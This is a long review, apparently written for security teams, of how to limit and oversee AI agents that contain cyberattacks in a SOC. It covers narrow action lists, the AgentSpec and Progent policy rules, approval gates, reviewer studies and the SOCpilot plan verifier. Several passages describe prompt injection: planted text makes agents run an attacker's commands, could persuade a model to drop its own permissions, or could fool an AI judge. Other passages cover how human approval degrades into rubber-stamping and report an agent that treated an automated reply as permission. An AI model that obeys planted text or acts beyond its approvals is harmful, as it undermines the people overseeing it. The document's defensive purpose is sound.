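Barbieri and colleagues ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. One agent looked for machines contacting an attacker's server, and the other looked for data being stolen. Both could request only a network block. In 13 trials, the system blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and the attack infected one machine and stole no files. In the other five, the attack infected seven machines and stole four files.

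Four of those five failures happened because the final answer contained no valid report. In the fifth, GPT-4o-mini submitted a valid report that failed to confirm the attack. In one of the four, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last message. The code reasonably ignored the earlier reports because the agent might have revised its conclusion, but the attack then continued. A SOC should send such a failure to an analyst instead of just recording it.

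The design includes a third check, that the target appears in the data the agent retrieved, though the prototype applies it only after the trial. Every block that ran had the right target, but one trial shows why this check wouldn't be enough. One outside machine was receiving both legitimate monitoring traffic on port 9200 and the attacker's traffic on port 8888. Both ports appeared in the data, so the check would have accepted a block on either. GPT-5.2 correctly chose port 8888, which it could do only because the action took a port as well as an address. This is a good reason not to make a tool's inputs too coarse when simplifying it.

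The trials repeated one attack three times for each combination of agent and model, and included no harmless activity. Barbieri and colleagues therefore can't estimate how often their agents would block legitimate traffic, and they acknowledge that an allowed call can still affect the wrong machine.

### Policy languages for live tool calls

Fixed permissions can't adjust to what an agent has just done. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack credential to post a meeting summary, but the same credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Policy languages let a company write rules for such situations, and ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs.

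*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, the rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money, and the user has to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. A SOC could write a similar rule that is triggered by a request to isolate a machine and calls an analyst if the machine is a server. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action, or prompt a model to reconsider, though the last leaves the decision to a model.

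Wang and colleagues report that their AgentSpec rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 percent of cases involving code, with delays of only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for agents that control robots, 95.56 percent of the actions those rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 70.96 percent of the risky actions. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so it doesn't stop unsafe actions that no rule covers.

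Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the opposite default. A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool call according to its arguments, forbidding rules come first, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set that a proposed policy would allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

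A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval only if it gives the agent new permissions. Suppose the policy allows the agent to isolate any of 400 staff laptops. Restricting isolation to LT-0412 takes effect immediately, but adding the payroll server needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the policies by looking for a call that the new one allows and the old one doesn't.

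Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. In these runs, the system automatically approved every policy expansion, so the results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies and don't show how well the approval requirement works. In a separate AgentDojo test where a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions.

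A SOC would need to change several parts of this design. Progent assumes that the initial request is trustworthy, but an agent started by an alert may begin with text from an attacker, so people should write its initial policy. Shi and colleagues also treat narrowing the agent's permissions as safe. In containment, an attacker could plant text that persuades the model to remove the permission to isolate an infected laptop, and the change would take effect without review. Progent's default message after a blocked call tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This is useful for booking a flight, but in containment the agent could retry the action on a different server. Progent can also stop the agent or notify a person, and either would suit containment better.

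*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two other objections: people make mistakes when writing policies, and Progent's updates depend on a model filtering out malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second only if someone reviews the expansions. Hand-written policies can still contain mistakes, and one forgotten exception could let an agent isolate a server.

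### The Agent Control Standard

AgentSpec and Progent both need a way to intercept tool calls, and the method differs between agent platforms. The Agent Control Standard aims to make this method the same on every platform. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, co-created the standard. OWASP announced in September 2026 that the standard had joined its generative AI security project.

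The standard has three parts. The first defines hooks, which are points where the platform pauses an agent and describes its next step to a separate program called the Guardian Agent. There are hooks for tool calls, stored memories and starting other agents. The Guardian Agent can allow, deny or modify the step. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, adds that it can ask about the step or defer it. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the standard.

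The second part specifies how to record each decision in formats that SIEM systems can already use. The third describes a live inventory of an agent's models, tools and data sources, which could help a SOC notice when somebody adds a connector. A platform needs to implement only a small core and can add the rest as needed.

The standard doesn't specify which accounts an agent may lock, so the company still has to write those rules. The company should also find out whether the Guardian Agent in a product is ordinary code or another language model, because planted text could manipulate a model. A hook covers only what passes through the agent platform, so the target system's own permissions are still necessary.

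The first public version of the Agent Control Standard, 0.1.0, is very new. MCP and A2A are two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, but a roadmap in a public copy of the standard's repository doesn't schedule support for denying and modifying steps over them until a third major version. A buyer should therefore test whether a product that claims to support the standard can stop a call.

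Microsoft has a separate, similarly named project, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points at which an agent's host software checks a policy, which can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Each check is independent, so if a rule depends on how many machines the agent has already isolated, the host has to supply that number. The checks do not review a whole plan before any of it runs. The specification is also designed to fail closed, so a broken policy check blocks the action. This is usually the right choice, but it could stop containment during an attack, so analysts need a way to isolate machines by hand.

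### What a narrow list costs

A short list of actions can't cover every attack. Suppose an intruder adds a rule to the accountant's mailbox that forwards her mail to an outside address. If the agent can only disable accounts and isolate laptops, it can't remove the rule, and her mail may still be forwarded after it has done both. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that repairs such as installing patches or restoring settings require either adding actions to the list or having a person do them.

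People who favour broader tools argue that narrow ones make the defender too slow. Maccherone warned that an agent with restricted agency will be worse at closing security gaps, and the Pusan National University design generates playbooks because fixed ones adapt poorly. Shi and colleagues, who built a system for restricting agents, share part of this concern. They note that an agent may discover only partway through a task which tools it needs, and in their tests, policies that could expand were more useful than policies fixed at the start.

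That is good evidence against freezing every permission before an investigation begins, but it comes from office tasks, where an extra permission usually lets an agent read or send a message. None of this work compares broad and narrow containment tools against unfamiliar attacks, so it is plausible but untested that broader tools would stop more of them.

Ordinary code can reject malformed commands and anything outside a short list of allowed actions, and PocketAgents stopped a known attack in most trials with a single action. But this evidence doesn't show how many real attacks a short list would miss, or how often the AI would apply an allowed action to the wrong target.

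An AI with broad read-only access and a short list of permitted actions keeps much of its flexibility, since most of the work in responding to an unfamiliar attack is finding out what happened. A few general actions can also cover many attacks. Isolating a laptop, for example, cuts off an intruder regardless of how they got in. The restriction is riskier for a company with no analysts at night, where an attack that needs an unlisted action may run for seven hours before anyone sees it. The company can reduce this risk over time by recording every request for an unlisted action, reviewing the requests, and testing useful actions before adding them to the list.

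## Deciding which actions run alone and which wait for a person

Narrow tools and credentials limit what an agent can do, but the company still has to decide which of the remaining actions the agent may carry out alone. The others go through an approval gate, where they wait until an authorised person allows them. If the agent tries to lock the accountant's account at two in the morning, an analyst has time to phone her first, but if someone really has stolen her password, the thief has longer to use it.

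### The case for and against automatic response

People who work in SOCs disagree about this trade-off. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026 and averaging 79 minutes each. They included analysts, engineers, managers, chief information security officers (CISOs) and red teamers, who test a company's defences by attacking them. Each participant suggested uses for language models, rated the impact and feasibility of those uses, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Participants also rated five risks that the researchers chose.

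One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. The CISOs considered automation essential because there were so many alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to sort "impossible traveler" alerts, which occur when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

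The number of alerts is a better reason to automate sorting than to automate containment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that takes over much of the sorting in a working SOC. Analysts there spent a lot of time collecting evidence from separate systems, so the assistant gathered the evidence and drafted the report, while analysts still made the final decision. This helps a busy day shift, but not a company with no analysts on duty overnight.

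A SOC manager in Thurner and colleagues' study described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model had no information about the company's routine. An agent with permission to isolate machines might have taken the backup server offline every night.

Most participants wanted a model to assist them rather than act alone. A majority also wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense when an analyst reviews every alert, but a model tuned this way would be a poor choice for an agent that locks accounts by itself.

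The study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who had experience with language models. They reported their perceptions, which the researchers didn't test. The paper's reviewers criticised Thurner and colleagues for labelling a finding as based on experience if even one participant had experienced it.

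The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted open-source code for security problems. Instructions planted in the material made the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite the agents' safeguards. The institute believes developers can't fix this within the model, because models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It also considers human oversight insufficient, because people under time pressure may approve requests without checking them properly.

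A closed list of actions would block the attack that Milanov and Khlaaf demonstrated, because the agent could no longer run arbitrary commands. But the institute's advice also covers agents whose output informs security-critical decisions, so it would rule out even an agent that only recommends a playbook to an analyst. This seems too strict for a company where nobody would otherwise read the alert until morning. The institute is right that an approval step protects nobody if the reviewer approves everything, and there is now some evidence on how often that happens.

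### A threshold for acting alone

The two analysts could both be right about different actions, since a locked account usually does much less harm than an isolated server. A simple rule can separate the two cases. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss the company avoids by acting now instead of after approval, and C the cost of a wrong containment. Acting alone saves L if the alert is real and costs C if it isn't. By the same reasoning as in Zhang and colleagues' cost model for tool calls, it is better on average when

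p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the SIEM raises 1,000 alerts, of which 2 percent are real. The model judges 95 percent of the real alerts and 3 percent of the harmless ones to be malicious. It is therefore right about 19 of the 20 real attacks and wrong about roughly 29 of the 980 harmless alerts, so

p = 19 / (19 + 29.4) ≈ 0.39

The model makes few mistakes on either kind of alert, but harmless alerts are so much more common that they make up most of the alerts it would act on. Whether 0.39 is good enough depends on the action. The costs below are invented and could be in any currency.

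| Action | C | L | Threshold | Decision when p is 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a staff account | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 | Run alone |
| Isolate a server | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.67 | Wait for approval |

Locking an account for every alert the agent judged malicious would prevent losses of 19,000 and cost the company about 2,900 in wrong locks. Isolating a server each time would prevent losses of 190,000 but cost nearly 590,000 in wrong isolations. To let the agent isolate servers alone, the company would need a model that misjudges fewer than 1 percent of harmless alerts instead of 3 percent.

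The result also depends on how common real attacks are. If only 0.2 percent of alerts were real, p would fall to about 0.06 for the same model, and even account locks should wait for a person. During an attack that made 20 percent of alerts real, p would rise to about 0.89, and the agent could isolate servers alone. A company should estimate p separately for each kind of alert, using past alerts whose outcome it knows. A model's confidence score of 90 percent can replace this estimate only if about 90 percent of its past answers with that score were right.

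L depends on how long approval takes. It might be 10,000 if an analyst answers within ten minutes, but 100,000 if the request has to wait seven hours for the morning shift. With the longer wait, the threshold for isolating the server would fall to 0.17, and the rule would favour letting the agent act alone. Before accepting that, the company should compare this option with the cost of having someone on call.

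### What the threshold leaves out

The estimate of p comes from ordinary alerts, but an attacker can deliberately trigger an alert, as with the failed sign-ins meant to lock out the finance director. A low threshold makes such an attack easier because the agent will act on weaker evidence. The company can exclude some accounts from automatic locking and limit how many the agent may lock without approval, for example to five an hour.

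A limit also helps because losses don't simply add up. Wrongly locking one account may cause a loss of 100, but locking everyone in the payroll department the day before payday would probably cause far more than 100 per person. An average can also hide targets where a mistake causes a much larger loss, such as a service account listed as a staff account. The company should set a separate threshold for each combination of action and target that it graded in its inventory. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a piece of evidence, should wait for a person whatever the value of p, because nobody can reliably estimate the loss.

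The rule compares only two options, but there are often others. The agent could end the account's open sessions immediately and ask before disabling the account. It could also act first and have an analyst review the action right afterwards. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which analysts gave an AI agent called CyberAlly more freedom as they came to trust it, and reversed blocks it had made unintentionally. Reviewing an action afterwards is reasonable for a firewall block that does little harm in its first few minutes, but not for isolating a server when the business would need a day to recover. The agent's record of correct decisions would also be a better reason than the analysts' trust to give it more freedom.

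The rule's most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer always makes the right decision.

### How often reviewers catch a bad request

The manager with the nightly backups also worried that people would gradually stop reviewing a language model's output. They would get used to the model in daily life and start using it at work, where it would also do well. One day they would skip the review because that was easier, then skip it again, and eventually the model would be making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few other participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Participants blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and growing trust, and some thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews.

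Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts from Claude Code, a coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

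Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, whereas a SOC analyst may be deciding whether to shut down her employer's server. She might do much better than they did, especially if many of the requests she sees are wrong and she has learnt to expect mistakes. But the decline during a session is a good reason not to send her dozens of requests per shift.

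A weak reviewer can make a gate worse than no gate. The table applies the 13.6 percent figure to the server example, only as an illustration. It shows the average cost per alert that the model classifies as malicious, assuming the reviewer never refuses a correct isolation.

| Arrangement | Cost of delay | Cost of wrong isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer refuses every wrong isolation | 3,900 | 0 | 3,900 |
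| Agent acts alone | 0 | 12,100 | 12,100 |
| Reviewer refuses 13.6% of wrong isolations | 3,900 | 10,500 | 14,400 |

With the weak reviewer, the company bears the cost of the delay and still carries out most of the wrong isolations. She would have to refuse about a third of them for the gate to be better than letting the agent act alone. A competent reviewer would cut the cost by far more, so the weak reviewer's results are not a good reason to remove the gate. If the company can't provide a competent reviewer, it should consider taking server isolation away from the agent.

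Asking a person about fewer actions helps only if someone decides in advance how to handle the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3 percent of the time.

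Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but posed little danger. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

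In a security operations center (SOC), asking a person to approve an action only postpones the decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action first against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of low-risk actions that can run automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong.

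### What the approver needs to see

A reviewer can't catch a mistake if the request doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Such a prompt typically shows a command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

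Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give people better information. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is acceptable and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces.

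| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

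Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per interface, that gain could be due to chance. Organising them that way made no difference to unsafe approvals when the violation depended on several linked steps. Half the requests were unsafe, which would be unusual for an office assistant but isn't far from the server example, where about 61 percent of the requests would be wrong.

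Even with the best interface, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. If an analyst did equally well on server isolations, the average cost in the earlier example would fall from 14,400 to about 6,900, not counting any real attacks she wrongly left alone.

A request to isolate a server could look like this invented one:

| Part of the request | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
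| Action and target | Isolate server SRV-07 from the network |
| Effect | Ordering, warehouse and invoicing stop for everyone |
| Evidence for an attack | 4 GB sent to 203.0.113.50 at 02:11, with a link to the log entry |
| Evidence against | A scheduled backup began at 02:00 |
| Recovery | 15 minutes to reconnect, a day to rerun failed jobs |
| Approver | The duty manager, or her deputy after 5 minutes |
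| Expiry | 02:35 |
| If nobody answers | Block 203.0.113.50, leave the server connected and keep phoning |

Ordinary code should fill in the approval request from the company's own records. If the agent writes the request, planted text that has misled the agent may also mislead the approver. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent did without relying on the agent's account.

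The approval request should include evidence against the action because approvers tend to accept a system's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's annotations were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an isolation should therefore be as easy as approving it, with no long form required only for refusals. It is less clear whether the request should also show the model's confidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes the lack of research on how such signals affect analysts when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

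The approver can judge how careful to be from the recovery time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether users can recover from an action, and using stronger warnings or a second confirmation when they can't.

An approval should apply only to the exact action and target shown on the screen. If the agent changes SRV-07 to SRV-08 afterwards, it needs a new approval. The gate should also accept only an authenticated answer from the named approver. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission, which this check would prevent. Naming one person also makes it clear who is responsible. When a message goes to a group of eight analysts, each can easily assume that another has checked the evidence.

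Approval requests need an expiry time because the facts can change before someone answers. If the duty manager does not answer until 09:00, the attack may be over and the server may be busy with the morning's orders. An IP address in the request may also belong to a different machine by then.

The agent should not treat silence as permission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having the agent pause if nobody answers, and telling the user that this will happen. Pausing is nearly always safe for an agent that sends emails, but during an attack it gives the intruder more time, so the company should choose a fallback for each action in advance. In the example, the fallback is to block one outside address, which is much easier to reverse than isolating the server.

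One approval for a whole response may also get more attention than a separate approval for each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some users probably just wanted a different plan, so the gap doesn't show that they notice danger more easily in plans. Still, a single request covering all five steps of the "compromised mailbox" playbook would interrupt an analyst less than five separate ones. It would need to show the most harmful step clearly.

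### Checking whether the gate works

If reviewers approve everything, the agent is effectively acting alone, even if company policy requires human approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a request, and examining a sample of their decisions. A manager who approves 200 isolations in a row, each within three seconds, is probably not reading the evidence.

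A low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is usually right, so the profile recommends planting incorrect requests. The system blocks these before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves them. A SOC could occasionally ask an analyst to isolate a healthy test server on evidence that clearly refers to another machine. The share of planted requests she refuses is the figure needed for the server example. Twenty planted requests would give only a rough estimate, but they could distinguish a reviewer who catches most mistakes from one who catches almost none.

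### Default settings in current products

A product's default settings may let it act alone before the company has made any of these decisions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a security product that, by default, closes reports of suspicious emails it judges harmless, so analysts don't spend time on them. The trial's organisers told some of the participating analysts that about 95 percent of the product's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 reports it closed would involve malicious emails. Closing a report can't lock anyone out, but it can hide an attack, the error that most worried the participants in Thurner and colleagues' study.

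Claude Code isn't a security product, but its default now lets a wider range of actions run without a person's approval. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of a person, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include isolating a company's server.

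According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex can instead run actions automatically inside a restricted environment called a sandbox and ask the user only when an action would reach outside it. A SOC could treat read-only investigation the same way, but a containment action always affects something outside the sandbox. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Codex also lets a user approve an action once or grant broader permission for a whole session. A SOC should disable session-wide permission for containment, because an analyst who approves isolating one laptop might unintentionally approve isolating the next fifty.

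Before connecting a product to its playbooks, a company should find out which actions run without approval, what happens when a request times out, and whether one approval can cover later actions. It should set these options explicitly and recheck them after updates, because a vendor can change a default, as Anthropic did.

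## Checking the AI's plan against fixed rules before it runs

An approver often has to judge a plan of several steps, and a plan can break company policy even when every step is on the permitted list. Suppose malware has infected the accountant's laptop, and the agent proposes two permitted steps, first restoring the laptop to a clean state and then collecting evidence from it. Company policy requires isolating an infected machine, collecting evidence before restoring anything, and getting a manager's approval for every restoration. The plan omits the isolation, restores the laptop before collecting evidence, and lacks the manager's approval. Checking only that "restore laptop" is a permitted, well-formed command would not catch any of these violations.

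A policy verifier, which is ordinary code rather than a model, can catch all three mistakes by checking proposed actions against fixed rules before they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that checking a whole plan in advance lets a system reject it before anything irreversible happens, but only if the complete plan is available. When an agent decides each step as it goes, a system like AgentSpec can check each tool call but can't account for steps the agent hasn't proposed yet.

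### SOCpilot's three types of rule

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for incident response plans. A model reads an incident and recommends a list of steps from a catalogue of five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host (a computer on the network), reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, and restore a host. The verifier then checks the list against three types of rule.

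| Type of rule | What the verifier checks | Repair | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Is a required action in the plan? | Insert it | Contain a host that shows signs of a reverse shell |
| Order | Does one action come before another? | Insert the missing earlier action | Collect evidence before restoring a host |
| Approval | Is there evidence that somebody approved the action? | Remove it, or hold it for a person | Restoring or isolating a host |

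A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine that gives an attacker a command line. An order rule that requires x before y holds for a plan a₁, …, aₙ when

for every aᵢ = y, there is an aⱼ = x with j < i

so a plan that never restores a host can't break the rule about evidence.

Barbieri and colleagues work through a plan that contains only "restore host":

1. The verifier finds no evidence collection before the restoration. It inserts "collect forensics" and records an order violation.
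2. It finds no approval for the restoration. It removes the step and records a missing approval.

The repaired plan contains only "collect forensics". It complies with the policy but does nothing to stop the attack, so an intruder on that machine would still be connected. An analyst should therefore see the original plan, the changes and the result. *VReAct* (2026), a general design for checking agents' plans, has the system report a failed check instead of quietly replacing the step with a weaker one. SOCpilot can also hold an unapproved action for a person instead of removing it, which would suit a working SOC better.

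Rules can also conflict. The study's policy requires isolating a host after a reverse shell, but it also requires approval for the isolation. The verifier seems to apply mandatory rules before approval rules, so without an approval on record it would insert the isolation and then remove it. Its check for circular ordering rules wouldn't catch this conflict. No incident in the study triggered the conflict, and a company writing its own rules should test for it.

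### The experiment on 200 incidents

Barbieri and colleagues tested SOCpilot on 200 closed incidents from one SOC in the financial sector. They chose incidents with structured records of the analysts' work and aimed for variety, so the sample doesn't show how common each kind of incident is. Malware and suspicious activity made up 149 of the 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the policy text in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans, none of which were run.

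For comparison, ordinary code translated the tasks analysts recorded for each incident into the same five actions. In the table, task coverage is the average share of the analysts' actions that also appear in the model's plan.

| Model and prompt | Plans with a violation | Restorations removed | Isolations removed | Task coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy text | 36% | 65 | 8 | 76% |
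| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy text | 87% | 173 | 9 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, no policy text | 54% | 104 | 9 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, policy text | 47% | 89 | 9 | 74% |
| Analysts | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Adding the policy made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse and GPT-5.2 slightly better, though Barbieri and colleagues consider the improvement borderline. The verifier changed 56 percent of the plans and removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). These removals did not change coverage. Three reruns gave similar results, removing 422 to 435 restorations and 35 isolations each time.

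Barbieri and colleagues don't claim to know why the policy text affected the models differently. A rule about restoring hosts may have made restoration look like an expected step. The answer format may also have contributed, because a model could return only a list of action names and couldn't write "restore the host if the manager agrees". The prompt without the policy text still said which actions needed approval, so the experiment compares more policy information with less, rather than none.

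A violation in this study means a model suggested a restricted action to an analyst who was going to review the plan anyway. That is much less serious than restoring a host without permission.

### How the scoring affected the results

The experiment tested only part of the policy. No incident matched the reverse-shell rule, and no plan broke the rule about evidence, so all 466 violations came from the two approval rules. Barbieri and colleagues separately tested a larger set of 18 candidate rules and 14 actions on the same incidents. Seventeen of the rules were triggered, and the verifier used every kind of repair. This second test shows that the code can insert and hold steps, but not how often models make mistakes that need those repairs.

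The analysts' perfect score is largely a result of how their compliance was measured. When only the approval rules apply, an analyst can break policy only by restoring or isolating a host without approval. The analysts' records contain isolations but no restorations. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the rules that translate recorded tasks into actions. An analyst who isolated a server without asking for approval would therefore still have counted as compliant.

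The unchanged coverage is also built in. Removing a restoration can't reduce a plan's overlap with the analysts' actions, because no analyst restored a host. Analysts isolated a host in 191 of the 200 incidents, and the verifier removed 35 isolations, all from the 36 plans for the other nine incidents. The paper doesn't state that isolation counts as approved exactly where an analyst isolated a host, but the counts fit that rule. Under such a rule, the verifier could never remove an isolation that an analyst had also chosen.

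A verifier in a live SOC can't look up what analysts will later do. If this one had removed every isolation as unapproved, average coverage would have fallen from about 77 to 47 percent, going by the published counts. Holding isolations for approval would avoid that loss, but the models proposed isolation in about 95 percent of their plans, so an analyst would have to approve one in almost every incident.

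The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because the study scored all 800 plans the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 65 restorations without the policy text and 173 with it, and these counts don't depend on any assumption about the analysts' approvals. The study is therefore good evidence that putting a policy in the prompt can backfire. It is weaker evidence that a verifier keeps useful steps, and it doesn't measure whether either model's plans would have stopped an attack. No independent team seems to have repeated it yet.

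### In the prompt, in a second model or in code

Policy text had a very different effect in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), which tested five models on 60 office requests that would break a company rule and 60 that wouldn't. In one of the risky requests, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder also holds a file meant only for managers and human resources staff. Without the rules in the prompt, the models broke policy in 286 of 300 runs on the risky requests. Adding general rules reduced this to 122.

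Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 54 violations in 60 risky requests to 15, the lowest count of the five models, while GPT-5.4 nano only improved from 59 to 51. The same Claude model had become much worse in SOCpilot, but the tasks, rules and scoring differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A company can't assume that a prompt that works for file sharing will work for containment. The wording of a rule can also change how often agents follow it, according to *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), which tested rules in the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session.

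*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, because they guide a model without guaranteeing anything. It recommends enforcing a rule outside the model whenever the company can define it precisely enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts 14 policy layers in production systems and finds that five still depend on the model obeying written instructions.

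A second model can instead judge whether the first model's actions follow the policy. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared such a judge with coded rules on 50 simulated airline service tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 46 percent of tasks with no check, 52 percent with coded rules and 58 percent with the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, coded rules lowered the success rate from 72 to 58 percent, while the judge raised it to 78 percent. The sample is small, and some of the gains for individual models could be due to chance.

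The code did badly because it blocked too many legitimate changes. It could read the details of a proposed booking but not the conversation, so it couldn't tell whether the customer had confirmed. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements were procedural, like getting this confirmation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the judge, none of the 104 legitimate attempts succeeded, so the judge's advantage seems to have come mostly from having more information. A SOC can give code much of the same information by storing each approval as a record that the code can read.

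Planted text can deceive an AI judge, just as it can deceive Gazani and colleagues' guardrails. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* considers such a judge better than relying on the agent to follow the rules itself, but still vulnerable to attack. Barbieri and colleagues rejected a judge for SOCpilot because its decisions can vary between runs and are hard to audit, although they didn't test one.

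| | Policy in the prompt | Second model as judge | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Varies with the model, task and wording | Can vary between runs and model versions | The same plan and facts always give the same result |
| Coverage | Anything the company can put into words, with no guarantee | Also covers vague rules and conversations, with some errors | Only conditions that code can read from reliable records |
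| Upkeep | Edit the text and retest the model | Edit the text and retest both models | Maintain the rules, the action list and the records they use |

These options work well together. Policy text in the prompt may reduce the number of bad plans, but the company should test whether it does. Code can then enforce every precise rule, such as "collect evidence before restoring a host". VReAct runs lightweight checks in code first and uses a model's judgement only where those checks are inconclusive. In a SOC, the model should be able to send a plan to an analyst but not to allow an action that the code forbids.

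*PolicyGuide* (2026), also by Kang, Yu and Hwang, turns a written policy into a diagram of steps. A verifying model tracks where each request stands and directs the agent to the next step. This helps keep the agent from skipping required steps as well as taking forbidden ones. On simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, it raised the average share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts from 42 to 62 percent. The largest gain, from 19 to 61 percent, was in telecom, where the procedure is the most structured.

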